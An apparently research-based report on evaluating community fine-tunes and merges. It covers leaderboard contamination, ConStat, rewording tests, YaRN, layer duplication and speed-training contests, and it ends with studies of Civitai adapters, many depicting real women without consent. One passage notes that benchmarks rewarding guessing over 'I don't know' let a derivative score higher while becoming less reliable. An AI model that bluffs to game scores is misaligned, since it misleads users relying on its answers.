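The leaderboard's tag for merged models depended on submitters being honest. In 2024, fblgit reported in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* that models whose own descriptions called them merges were appearing as ordinary fine-tunes. Hugging Face's team asked for examples and offered to flag them.

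Contamination was harder to deal with, because merges passed it on. The leaderboard team flagged or removed several suspiciously good 7B models, but it never officially flagged Marcoroni-7B-v3, whose ancestors were already under suspicion. Other makers used that model in their own merges. Participants in the discussion *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* traced one line of descent from it, through a merge of fourteen models, a further merge and a fine-tune, to Beagle14-7B, four generations later. By then, the maker of Marcoroni-7B-v3 had deleted it. Nobody in the discussion proved that Marcoroni-7B-v3 was contaminated.

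In the same discussion fblgit, who had made one of Marcoroni's ancestors, argued that a few leaked maths problems could not add two points on a science test, and that flagging the top 50 models would hide real progress. Beagle14's maker, mlabonne, was embarrassed to have inadvertently spread contaminated models and thought they should all be flagged, including his own. But he agreed with fblgit that the maths test was a bad one, and he thought the merges seemed better than the uncontaminated models. These views are compatible, since a merge can inherit both leaked answers and real ability from its parents. There was no measurement of how much of each score came from the leak, and a flag couldn't provide one. The team also had to investigate every reported model by hand, because it had no way to make people declare their models' parents or training data.

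Hugging Face replaced all the tests on its leaderboard in June 2024. In *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, it explained that the old tests had become too easy, some contained errors, and questions from GSM8K and TruthfulQA had appeared in popular fine-tuning datasets. The new version had six harder tests, including competition maths, graduate-level science and murder mysteries about a thousand words long. Users could vote on which models to test first.

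It also changed the average. Each score became the share of the distance between random guessing and a perfect result:

$$\text{adjusted score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{100 - \text{chance}}$$

Suppose model A scores 0 on a free-response test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. The plain averages are 26 and 25, so A ranks higher. But guessing would average 50 on the two-option test. If scores are rescaled so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 100, with anything below chance counted as 0, A averages 2 and B averages 5. Uplift figures from before and after this change are therefore not comparable, even if they come from the same test.

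The second version stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025. By then it had scored 4,576 models (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*), including the layer-duplicated model that had led it in 2024. Hugging Face said it ended submissions because the version's tests did not cover reasoning and tool use, where models were improving fastest. Together the two versions had produced about 12,000 sets of scores.

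The next day a Hugging Face employee, burtenshaw, recommended other rankings, such as Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. One model maker objected that these alternatives mostly rank the big developers' models, so community makers had lost the only place to compare their work with everyone else's. The complaint was fair, because no one has since tested derivatives on that scale in a single harness.

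A system for collecting scores replaced the leaderboard. In February 2026 Hugging Face launched Community Evals, which InfoQ describes in *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). The owner of a benchmark publishes a file that specifies how to run it, and the site gathers results from model pages into a ranking. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub*, each score is stored in a file alongside the model, with a badge for verified or community-provided results. In the same month the EvalEval Coalition, a group from several institutions, started Every Eval Ever to collect results now scattered across papers, blogs and logs.

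Both make it easier to find a claim and see how its author tested it, but they don't ensure that anyone tested the parent and the derivative under the same conditions. An evaluator can use these scores to choose candidates but still has to run the comparison.

### Measuring contamination with ConStat

Makers of community models seldom publish their training data, so checking it for test questions is rarely possible. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) instead defines a model as contaminated if the model scores higher on a benchmark than its performance on similar questions would predict, whatever the cause.

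The method has five steps:

1. Choose a reference test that resembles the benchmark.
2. Run about 20 models from reputable developers on both, and add an imaginary model that guesses at random.
3. Fit a smooth curve that converts a score on the reference test into the expected score on the benchmark. This corrects for one test being harder than the other.
4. Run the suspect model on both tests. Its inflation is its actual benchmark score minus the score the curve predicts.
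5. Repeat the calculation many times with random redraws of the reference models and questions, to see how much the result could vary by chance.

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60 per cent on the reference test. The curve predicts a benchmark score of 37 per cent for such a model, but it scores 72, so the inflation is 35 points.

The meaning of the inflation depends on the reference test. If rewording the original questions removes the advantage, the model has memorised their exact text. If the advantage remains after rewording but disappears on new questions of the same type, the model has learned the particular problems. A gap that appears only on a different benchmark for the same skill is the least serious finding and may have an innocent cause. For example, Microsoft's Phi-2 showed 39 points of inflation on GSM8K when the reference was a multiple-choice maths test. Dekoninck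 and colleagues suspect this was because GSM8K let the model write out its reasoning and the other test did not.

The ConStat paper tested its method on models deliberately trained on benchmark questions or reworded versions of them. Using new questions, ConStat detected 98 per cent of these models, compared with 71 per cent for the best rival method. Each model had trained on only half of a benchmark, so the gap between its scores on the two halves showed how much the training had inflated its score. ConStat's estimates closely matched that gap.

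They then applied it to the three 7B models that ranked highest on the Open LLM Leaderboard as of 4 May 2024: Mistroll-7b-v2.2, Experiment26-7b and multi_verse_model. All three showed more than 10 points of inflation on GSM8K, on the science test ARC and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. But these figures come from comparisons with different benchmarks, which show the mildest kind of inflation. The inflation was about 7 points when measured against new questions written in the style of GSM8K. This is stronger evidence of a problem, but the models' makers may not have introduced it. Mistral 7B itself showed 8 points on the same comparison, and the three models could have inherited the inflation if they descend from it, as many of the leading 7B models did.

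Dekoninck and colleagues suggest another explanation that involves no leaked questions. The leaderboard had thousands of models, and people who merge models often choose the mixing proportions that score best on benchmarks. Luck in a single round of selection can't account for 10 points, since even the luckiest of a thousand equally good models would gain only about 4 points on GSM8K's 1,319 questions. But some top models came from more than twenty successive merges and fine-tunes. If each maker starts from models that others have already selected on the same questions, the gains can accumulate and produce a model adapted to the test, even though none of its makers trained on it.

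Because the parent model may be contaminated too, the most useful figure is the difference between a derivative's gain over its parent on public questions and its gain on fresh ones. If the derivative gains 11 points on 500 public questions and 4 on 500 fresh ones of similar difficulty, the gain worth reporting is 4 points, and about 7 points did not carry over. With a standard error of 1.5 points for each gain, the difference has a standard error of about 2.1, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

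### Why rewording is not enough

New test questions are expensive to write. The 448 questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, cost over 120,000 dollars, or about 270 dollars each. Many researchers have therefore tried to make old benchmarks useful again by changing them automatically.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of altering benchmark questions, including replacing words with synonyms, translating the questions into Chinese and having a language model write variations. They trained ten models that had passed three checks for contamination on the test questions of five benchmarks. In the mild version, they mixed the questions with 20,000 other examples and trained for one pass, while in the intensive version they trained on the questions alone for three passes.

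Each method of changing the test questions was judged by two measures. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the change. Resistance is the share of changed questions on which the model gets the same result before and after contamination. Total scores can hide low fidelity or low resistance. Suppose that on a changed test of five questions, a clean model solves questions 1 and 2 and a contaminated one solves 4 and 5. Both score 40 per cent, but their results match only on question 3, so the test is not measuring the same thing in both models.

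None of the 20 methods was significantly more resistant on all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged, and none did well on both measures. Small changes left the memorised answers useful, while large ones altered what the question tested. Rewording also missed much of the inflation in the ConStat experiments. Among the deliberately contaminated GSM8K models that the reworded test caught, measured inflation was on average 2.3 times as large with new questions as with reworded ones.

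A reworded benchmark can reveal a problem, but a good score on one is weak evidence that there is none. Evaluators need questions that the maker could not have seen, either because they were written after the derivative model's release or because they were kept private. Evaluators should run private questions only on their own machines, because sending them to a hosted model reveals them to its operator. For skills such as arithmetic or programming, a program can generate new problems and check the answers, so a private set can cost far less than 270 dollars a question.

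### What the scores measure

A derivative can pass all of these checks and still lack the ability that the benchmark is named after. Social scientists use the term "construct validity" for whether a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure. Kearns examined construct validity using leaderboard results for 4,395 models on 19 groups of reasoning tasks, from working out dates to detecting sarcasm.

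Earlier researchers looked for a few underlying abilities that would explain AI models' scores on many tests, as psychologists do with people. One of those studies found that a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation. Kearns argues that this factor, which resembles general intelligence, is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. He proposes instead that a model's size influences several abilities, which in turn influence its scores, and that each test also has its own error. This approach fitted the data better than the psychologists' approach and predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the computer scientists' usual method.

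A high rank may therefore reflect a model's size more than its maker's skill. Uplift mostly avoids this problem because a fine-tune has the same number of parameters as its parent, although a model with stacked layers has more. Error specific to each test matters more. A model could gain on one maths benchmark by learning its answer format, so an evaluator should call this a gain in maths only if it also appears on maths benchmarks that look different.

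*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that the tests in the leaderboard's second version generally gave no credit for "I don't know". Training a derivative to guess instead of admitting ignorance can therefore raise its score while making it less reliable. Counting wrong answers separately from missing ones reveals the change, provided the test lets the model decline to answer.

The last step is to check whether the model has got worse at other tasks. These losses can be large, and they also occur in developers' own fine-tunes. When Hugging Face launched the second version of its leaderboard, Meta's chat version of Llama 3 70B scored 4.9 on graduate-level science after the adjustment for guessing, compared with 19.7 for the base model. Hugging Face wondered whether the extensive chat training had damaged the model's knowledge. It also found that some chat versions did much worse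 than their base models at competition maths, apparently because they had become too wordy. The test harness could have caused part of the drop in maths scores, and repeating the test with a longer answer limit would help to show how much.

A sensible set of tests for a community fine-tune covers general knowledge, maths, programming, instruction-following, long documents and any language the parent model handles well. If the results of ten tests are independent, the usual 5 per cent significance threshold gives a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so any apparent loss needs a second run on new questions.

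A test that finds no loss may have too few questions to detect one. If the two models disagree on 10 per cent of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2.2 points, so a loss of 4 points could easily be missed. The evaluator should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then use enough questions to rule it out. At the same rate of disagreement, ruling out a loss of more than 2 points with 95 per cent confidence takes about 680 questions, even if the two models get the same score.

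## Testing techniques shared on forums

A technique can be measured only by its effects on the models people apply it to. Anyone can apply a new sampling method or layer change to hundreds of models, including ones released years later, and it may help one and damage another. The uplift of a single derivative is therefore weak evidence about the technique. Suppose a technique changes the scores of five parents by 3, 1, 0, 0 and −2 points. Its inventor may announce the 3-point gain, but the average is 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.8, which gives little reason to expect a gain on a sixth model.

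Testing a technique takes six steps:

1. Find the earliest dated description, along with any older method it builds on.
2. Restate the method as a formula or a short procedure, with every setting, so that someone could apply it without the inventor's code.
3. Apply it to several parents of different sizes and families, with the settings fixed in advance, and report every uplift.
4. Remove one part at a time, and check whether some simpler change does the same job.
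5. Record how much it adds to the cost of running the model.
6. Record when each program and each developer adopts it.

### Lengthening the text a model can read

Meta trained its first LLaMA models on passages of about 2,000 tokens, and their output broke down on anything much longer. The limit came from how the models track word order. To decide which earlier tokens matter, a model compares each token with the ones before it, and the comparison has to reflect how far apart they are. LLaMA and many later models use rotary position embedding for this. It divides the lists of numbers being compared into pairs and rotates each pair by a fixed angle for every step along the text, like the hand of a clock. For any given pair, the difference in rotation between two tokens then depends only on the distance between them.

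If each list has $w$ numbers, pair $d$ (counting from 0) turns by

$$\theta_d = b^{-2d/w}$$

radians per token, where the base $b$ is 10,000. In LLaMA $w$ is 128, so the fastest hand goes round once every 6.3 tokens and the slowest once every 54,000 or so. Over 2,048 tokens, the slowest hand covers only about 4 per cent of its circle. A longer text moves the slow hands to angles that never occurred in training.

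*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) reports that a hobbyist called kaiokendev and a team at Meta found the same way to extend a model's context window at about the same time. They divided every token's position by a factor $s$ and trained the model further, a method called position interpolation. With $s = 4$, a text of 8,192 tokens fits into the original range of 2,048 positions. But the method also slows the fastest-rotating components of the position encoding, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart.

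In June 2023 Bowen Peng, under the name bloc97, posted an alternative on r/LocalLLaMA. He left the positions alone and changed the base:

$$b' = b \cdot s^{w/(w-2)}$$

With $s = 4$, the base rises from 10,000 to about 40,900. The fastest hand still goes round every 6.3 tokens, a hand in the middle slows by a factor of 2, and the slowest hand slows by a factor of exactly 4. Peng chose the exponent so that the fastest hand would keep its speed and the slowest would slow as much as it does under interpolation. He called the method "NTK-aware" after neural tangent kernel theory, which predicts that a network has trouble learning fine detail when its inputs lack fast-changing components. The method required changing one number and no training.

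Further tests revealed a weakness in the method. According to an EleutherAI blog post, the change of base beats interpolation on an unmodified model but does worse after training on long texts, because some of the middle hands slow down too little and still reach unfamiliar angles. Peng's fix, which he posted on GitHub as a proposed code change, treats the hands separately. Hands that go round many times within the original length stay as they are, hands that never complete a turn slow by the full factor $s$, and those in between get a mixture. YaRN, the method in the paper, adds a temperature setting that makes the model concentrate its attention slightly more.

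Peng and colleagues compared all four versions by stretching LLaMA 7B to 16 times its original length, with 400 steps of training each. These are the scores on ordinary short tests:

| Method | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.0 | 77.8 | 35.7 | 34.3 |
| Interpolation | 44.8 | 70.2 | 25.9 | 34.1 |
| Change of base | 47.4 | 73.9 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Separate treatment of hands | 48.5 | 76.6 | 32.7 | 33.4 |
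| YaRN | 48.1 | 77.2 | 30.0 | 35.1 |

The last two rows differ only in the temperature setting, so comparing them shows its effect. It makes little difference on three of the tests and lowers the MMLU score by 2.7 points, so the argument for using it depends on its results on long texts. Every method makes the model lose some knowledge, and interpolation leaves its MMLU score barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Peng and colleagues conclude that their trained models keep their original abilities, which is a little generous, because even the newer Llama 2 13B lost 3.0 points on MMLU at 16 times its original context length and 3.9 at 32 times.

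"YaRN: Efficient Context Window Extension of Large Language Models" mainly measured performance on long texts by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. For a Llama 2 7B model extended with YaRN to handle longer texts, perplexity fell from 3.56 with 8,192 tokens of a document as context to 2.37 with 131,072, so the model was making some use of distant text. The test covered only ten documents, and low perplexity does not guarantee that a model can answer questions about the text. The model was also asked to retrieve a five-digit number hidden in meaningless text, which is closer to a real task but very easy. An evaluator repeating the work today would add questions that require combining facts from distant parts of a document.

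None of these methods adds computation per token, because a program can compute the rotations in advance, but reading a longer text still takes more memory and time. Training LLaMA 7B to read 32,000 tokens with YaRN took 128 hours on an A100 graphics card, compared with 640 hours for Meta's interpolation to 16,000. The temperature formula worked unchanged on every size of LLaMA and Llama 2 tested, but EleutherAI reports that Mistral 7B needed a different coefficient, which tests on Llama models alone would not have shown.

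The method spread quickly. In a second Reddit post, Peng's co-author Jeffrey Quesnelle, writing as emozilla, proposed raising $s$ gradually as a text grows, and Alibaba's Qwen 7B used this version by August 2023. Meta released Code Llama with a base of one million the same month. When the YaRN paper came out on 31 August, cebtenzzre (2023) was already adding the version that treats hands separately to llama.cpp, in *llama: implement YaRN RoPE scaling*, and switched to YaRN within days. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models also use YaRN. *YaRN* appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024, so an evaluator who read only conference papers would have dated the gain almost a year late.

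Code Llama shows why claims that a developer adopted a forum technique need care. Meta called its method "adjusted base frequency", and Peng and colleagues, not Meta, linked it to the Reddit post. Meta's researchers may have copied the idea or reached it independently, as they had with interpolation. Meta's setting also differs from what the formula suggests. Peng and colleagues calculate that a base of one million corresponds to extending the text 88.6-fold, but the usable length grew only about 25-fold, to 100,000 tokens. It is safest to record that a model uses the same method, and to credit the forum only where the developer does.

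### Running some layers twice

Layer duplication is harder to judge because its best-known success is a place on a leaderboard. In *LLM Neuroanatomy* (2026), its inventor, David Noel Ng (dnhkng), describes how he found which layers of Qwen2-72B to repeat. The model has 80 layers, so there are 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 possible blocks of consecutive layers to repeat, or 3,241 configurations including the original model.

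Testing each configuration of repeated layers on full benchmarks would have taken years on two gaming graphics cards, so Ng used two short tests that a script could score. One had 16 arithmetic questions, such as the cube root of a 14-digit number, which the model had to answer without writing out any steps. The other came from EQ-Bench, where the model reads about a social situation and rates how strongly a character feels certain emotions. He chose two very different skills because a change that improved both was less likely to be a trick specific to one. The best configuration repeated seven layers near the middle. He applied it to another hobbyist's fine-tune of Qwen2-72B and submitted the result to the Open LLM Leaderboard.

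Ng reports an average improvement of 2.61 per cent and an improvement of 17.72 per cent on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. He does not say whether these are percentages of the parent's score or percentage points, but the arithmetic settles it. If they were points, the six changes would average 4.87, not 2.61. If they are relative, the parent's score is the new score divided by one plus the change, and the totals agree:

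| Test | New score | Reported change | Parent's score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 79.96 | −2.05% | 81.63 | −1.67 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 58.77 | +2.51% | 57.33 | +1.44 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 38.97 | +8.16% | 36.03 | +2.94 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 17.90 | +2.58% | 17.45 | +0.45 |
| Long stories (MuSR) | 23.72 | +17.72% | 20.15 | +3.57 |
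| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 49.20 | +0.31% | 49.05 | +0.15 |
| Average | 44.75 | +2.61% | 43.61 | +1.14 |

The gain of 17.72 per cent is 3.57 points on the leaderboard's scale, which adjusts for guessing so that one ordinary point on MuSR counts as about 1.6. Without the adjustment, the gain is about 2.3 points, or 17 more correct answers out of 756. If the two models disagree on 10 per cent of the questions, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so the gain is roughly two standard errors. That is weak evidence for the largest of six results. The maths gain is more convincing. It is 2.94 points on 1,324 problems, with no adjustment for guessing, which is 3.4 standard errors at the same rate of disagreement. If the models disagree on 20 per cent of questions, the MuSR gain falls to 1.4 standard errors and the maths gain to 2.4.

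Ng chose the layers using his own short tests rather than the leaderboard's, so luck in the search could not inflate the leaderboard scores. The model's first place is still poor evidence for the technique, because the parent model already scored 43.61, compared with 44.75 for Ng's version.

The same problem affects the models that followed. In early 2026 the top four models on the closed leaderboard, with averages from 50.77 to 52.08, all descended from Ng's model through further fine-tuning. Ng suspects that the extra training repaired the join where the model jumps back to an earlier layer. Testing this would require applying the same fine-tuning to a model without the repeated layers, and he doesn't report that comparison.

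Each token passes through 87 layers instead of 80, so it takes about 9% more computation. The model's working memory of the text grows by the same proportion. The weights take up no extra space if the program reuses the same seven layers, but the published file stores copies of them and has 78 billion parameters.

#### Attempts to repeat the result

A hobbyist's test on a much smaller model needs repeating on new questions before it can confirm the finding. Austin's Nerdy Things' *One Layer, +12%* describes testing all 667 configurations of Qwen3-4B, which took about nine hours on one gaming card. Repeating a single layer raised the combined score from 1.054 to 1.179, or 11.9 per cent, although Ng had found that repeating one layer almost never helps. The test had only 16 arithmetic and 16 emotion questions, and the combined score adds the averages of the two sets, so the gain equals about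 two questions' worth of credit. It also comes from the best of 35 single-layer repeats. Fourteen of the 35 beat the original model, about as many as chance would produce.

Larger studies found that plain repetition usually does harm. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, tested seven families of models and found that scores fell almost everywhere. They attribute this to the later layers, which training has prepared for the output of one pass through the block, not two. Their alternative takes several smaller steps towards the same end point. If $g(x)$ is the block's output for an input $x$, they repeat

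$$x \leftarrow x + \frac{1}{K}\left(g(x) - x\right)$$

One technique is to run a block in $K$ smaller steps and then mix the result with the ordinary output. If a block always added 10 to a number, running it twice would add 20, while two half-steps would add 10. In a real model, the second half-step differs from the first, so it can correct errors the first one made.

Their largest gain was 2.64 points, for Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro. They describe their main results both as free of tuning for individual tests and as the best configuration for each model family, so the largest gains may partly reflect selection. For a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they fixed the settings in advance, and accuracy rose on all eight tests by 0.2 to 1.1 points, averaging 0.5. That average is a better forecast of the gain for an untested model.

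*There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026), a Microsoft study, comes closest to a full test of the idea. Simply repeating seven middle layers in Qwen3-8B, which is Ng's method on a smaller model, cut the score on 500 maths problems from 76.3 to 54.0. Smaller steps avoided the damage but added less than a point on the same problems and took 1.7 times as long to run. Taking the most common of several answers from the unmodified model added four to five points.

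They also trained models with and without repeated layers on the same data for the same number of steps, which is the comparison that Ng's descendants lack. The scores make no allowance for the extra computation that the repeated layers use:

| Model | Without repeated layers | With repeated layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 44.2 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 82.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5 | 85.9 |

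These are average scores on two maths tests, and only the gain for the smallest model is larger than chance would explain. When the ordinary 0.8B model could use as much computation, for instance on longer answers, the version with repeated layers still led by 48.0 to 45.1. Part of this lead arose because small models often repeat the same reasoning until they reach the length limit, and the repeated layers helped this one finish. A rule that ends the reasoning shortly before the limit, with no extra computation, raised the ordinary 0.8B model to 54, well above the version with repeated layers. When both versions had the rule, the one with repeated layers led again, by 57.3 to 54.8 for the same computation. The technique therefore helps where memory is too small for a larger model, but an announcement that compared it only with the original model would have exaggerated the benefit.

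In another of their checks, a simpler change could explain the gain. A search on Qwen3-1.7B found a set of layers that, when repeated, reduced perplexity by 17.1 per cent. Raising the temperature of the unmodified model reduced it by 27.4 per cent. The model had been overconfident, and both changes made it less confident. Repeating the layers also lowered its maths score from 68.2 to 59.2.

These studies don't refute Ng's result. The largest model that Sukthanker and Cameron modified had 32 billion parameters. It gained 0.4 to 1.7 points on six tests, but evaluating it took 2.9 times as long. Ng thinks that larger models have more clearly separated groups of layers. If so, his method may work better at 72 billion parameters. To settle the question, researchers would need to repeat his comparison on several large models, using a few thousand new questions and giving the original models 9 per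 cent more computation.

### Speed-training contests

Ng and Peng each chose their own tests, whereas a public contest can give everyone the same hardware and target. In 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan started such a contest, based on a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Contestants train the model from scratch on eight H100 graphics cards until its prediction error on unseen web text falls to a set level, and the fastest time wins. Each entry includes its code and training logs. Because training runs vary, anyone claiming a new record must do enough runs to show that the method reaches the target reliably.

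The record fell from an initial 45 minutes to just under three by January 2025, a speed-up of about 15 times in eight months. Each record builds on the previous code, so the history also shows how much each change contributed. In October 2024 Jordan introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting the weights during training, and the record fell from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. That is a speed-up of 1.26 times on this task over a strong baseline that other people had already tuned.

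Training times can fall even when training methods don't improve. Later that month the record went from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes because contestants moved to a newer version of PyTorch, the software they used for training. An evaluator can separate gains from better methods and gains from faster software by recording how much text the model needs to reach the target as well as how long it takes. A technique that saves a fifth of the time on old code may also save much less on code that already includes other improvements, so the fair test is to take the current record and remove one technique at a time.

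The contest also has a narrow target, the prediction error of a 124-million-parameter model. A method that works at that size may fail at 100 billion parameters, and a lower prediction error doesn't necessarily mean better maths or programming. Muon did work in a larger model. In February 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI scaled it up to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues later used in their experiments. Contests like this measure progress in training from scratch. There is no equally established contest for improving an existing model, although one would be easy to set up with a fixed starting model, one gaming graphics card, a day of training and a private test.

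### From forum to laboratory

The time between a forum post and a developer's use of the idea matters for forecasting, because a technique that developers adopt improves every later model from the start. Once that happens, it also stops being an advantage that the community has over the laboratories. The three cases give very different figures:

| Technique | First public description | First known use by a developer | Lag |
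|---|---|---|---|
| Change of base | June 2023 | August 2023 (Qwen 7B, Code Llama) | About 2 months |
| Muon | October 2024 | February 2025 (Moonlight) | About 4 months |
| Repeated layers without training | March 2026 | None known by December 2026 | At least 9 months |

The last row depends on what counts as the first description. In November 2023, a hobbyist called Alpindale released Goliath-120b, which sends the output of later layers back into earlier ones. Ng uploaded his own model in 2024, so anyone could have inspected its layers, but he didn't explain how he chose them until March 2026. He said in a Hacker News discussion, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026), that he had delayed because he wanted to write a formal paper, which he gave up on as a hobbyist with no affiliation. Researchers picked up the method within weeks. In April, *Inference-Path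 Optimization via Circuit Duplication in Frozen Visual Transformers* (2026) applied it to a model that identifies marine species, trying all 66 blocks of two or more layers. The catalogue should therefore keep separate dates for the first model file, the first explanation and the first independent test.

Developers do use a related method. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a developer making an 8-billion-parameter model deeper by copying a range of middle layers, then continuing to train it. Ng, however, guessed in the same discussion that large laboratories had lost interest in duplicating layers because an early attempt, SOLAR 10.7B, needed further training before it improved. The Mi:dm work does not count as adopting Ng's technique, since the report appeared before his explanation and its method requires the extra training.

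Averaging the known lags is misleading because it leaves out techniques that no developer has adopted. Suppose developers have adopted three techniques out of ten, after 2, 4 and 6 months, and the other seven are still unused after two years. The average lag for the adopted techniques is four months, but the median lag for all ten is at least two years. An evaluator should count each of the seven as a lag of at least 24 months, just as analysts of medical trials count patients who are still alive at the end of a study as having survived at least that long.

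### The techniques that failed

People who try an idea and see no gain rarely post about it, and the posts they do write rarely get much attention, so a list of well-known techniques overstates how often community ideas succeed. Ng is unusual in describing months spent on tests that didn't work and single-layer repeats that made the model worse.

Suppose hobbyists try 200 ideas, of which 10 work. Their tests detect 8 of those 10, but about 5 of the 190 useless ideas (2.5 per cent) also look like a clear improvement by chance. If people post only their successes, the forum has 13 promising techniques, 5 of which do nothing. About 62 per cent of the techniques an evaluator reads about there would work, compared with 5 per cent of all the ideas tried. The proportion of useless techniques on the forum would be higher if people judged them on only 32 questions, or tried hundreds of settings and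 kept the best.

Some failures leave traces. GitHub keeps proposed changes that a project rejected or abandoned, often with the test results that led to the decision. Other clues include settings that developers added to a program and later removed, and replies to a forum post from people who could not repeat the result.

A better estimate comes from choosing techniques before knowing what became of them. An evaluator can take every post on r/LocalLLaMA from one month that proposes a new method, draw 30 at random, and run the same tests on each method using the same parent models. An archive from the time is better than today's forum because people delete posts that turn out to be wrong. The result is an estimate of the share of proposed techniques that work, along with the average gain and running cost. The sample still misses ideas that nobody posted, but it includes the many posts that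 got few replies.

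## Measuring progress in image and video models

An evaluator can judge a language-model technique by counting correct answers, but pictures have no correct answers to count. Most people who retrain image models also add one thing at a time, such as a character, a drawing style or, in video, a kind of movement. Most published evidence therefore consists of counts of files, downloads and uploads, and very little of it compares a retrained model with the original.

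### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most open image models are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes part of it, often 15 to 50 times. A number called the seed determines the starting noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture with each seed. Some newer models, such as Flux, use a closely related method called flow matching.

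The prompt works through a setting called guidance. At each step the model makes one prediction without the prompt, $\epsilon_0$, and one with it, $\epsilon_c$, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_0 + \omega\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_0)$$

If the two predictions for some point are 0.2 and 0.3, a guidance scale $\omega$ of 5.5 gives 0.75. A higher scale makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, but a very high one produces garish colours and distortions.

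### Ability spread over many files

A particular face or an illustrator's linework is much harder to describe in words than most of what people want from a language model, so someone who wants one of these usually trains or downloads a LoRA adapter for it. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found that 94 per cent of the 232,164 items on Civitai were adapters and 4 per cent were complete models.

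Evaluators therefore cannot score any single model for everything the community has added. A test of a base model with one adapter covers one subject, and loading hundreds of adapters at once does not work. *AutoLoRA* (2025) presents a program that picks and combines suitable adapters for each prompt, and notes that good results become harder to guarantee as more adapters are combined.

The number of files is a poor substitute for a score. *Adapters as Data* (2026) describes a research collection of 64,974 face adapters that covers only 9,256 people, with a median of six adapters per person. *CollectionLoRA* (2026), by contrast, puts 50 visual effects into one adapter.

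Coverage would be a better measure. An evaluator could pick 500 subjects at random from a fixed list of birds, buildings and cartoon characters, for example, and count how many the base model can draw recognisably. The evaluator would then repeat the count using the best adapter available for each subject on a given date. If the totals were 300 and 380, adapters would have raised coverage from 60 to 76 per cent. Repeating the count for successive dates would give a time series. This measure would miss general improvements, such as better hands or lettering, which need a separate test. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this kind.

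### The direction of the community's effort

The two largest studies from 2025 both rely on metadata, the structured records that hosting sites keep about each file. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied models that depict real people. They first collected every Civitai model that its maker had tagged "Celebrity", from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. These 34,439 models had 14.9 million downloads and make up nearly all of the study's headline figure of almost 35,000.

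The second part covered Civitai and Hugging Face. The team searched for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names, dropped those with few downloads, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. About 2,080 depicted real people, and 96 per cent of these depicted women. Separately, 97 of the 100 most-downloaded "Celebrity" models depicted women. None of the descriptions the team examined mentioned the person's consent.

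Uploads of such models jumped in August 2024, when the developer Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44 per cent of the Flux adapters in the Civitai sample depicted real people. The timing suggests that a better base model drove some of the growth, and an evaluator should not credit that part to the community's skill. Access also matters, because makers reported needing as few as 20 pictures, a 24-gigabyte graphics card and 15 minutes. One account made 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 makers made only one each.

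Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons. Their study measures supply and interest, and cannot show whether the likenesses improved.

Wagner and Cetinic collected the records of more than 40 million images and 230,000 models from Civitai over nearly the same period. The site had marked 33,804 adapters as depicting real people, within 2 per cent of the number tagged "Celebrity". Removing fictional characters, groups and uncertain cases, and combining models of the same person, left 16,078 names, about half the number of files.

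The clearest trend is in the pictures people posted on Civitai, which rates each one on a five-level scale. The share above the mildest level rose from 41 per cent in January 2023 to 80 per cent in December 2024. Not all of these pictures are explicit, because the second level includes revealing clothing and violence. Automatic classifiers also tend to give pictures of women too high a rating. But the rise is large, and requests moved in the same direction. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined 4,847 requests for which Civitai users offered a reward between October 2023 and January 2025. Nearly half explicitly asked for adult content, and the proportion grew steadily.

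Anime was the other major interest, tagged on about 30 per cent of models. A laboratory benchmark of realistic objects in ordinary scenes would miss much of what this community tries to improve. But the studies describe only what people made and wanted, and a community can produce more of something without getting better at it.

### What each measure misses

Blind votes are the most direct evidence of quality. In *CollectionLoRA*, ten professional evaluators chose the best of four unlabelled pictures in each of 50 sets. For visual quality, they chose the adapter's pictures 49.9 per cent of the time and the unmodified base model's 35.0 per cent. Ten people are too few to represent general taste, however many pictures they judge, and they may choose the prettier picture even when it lacks a requested object.

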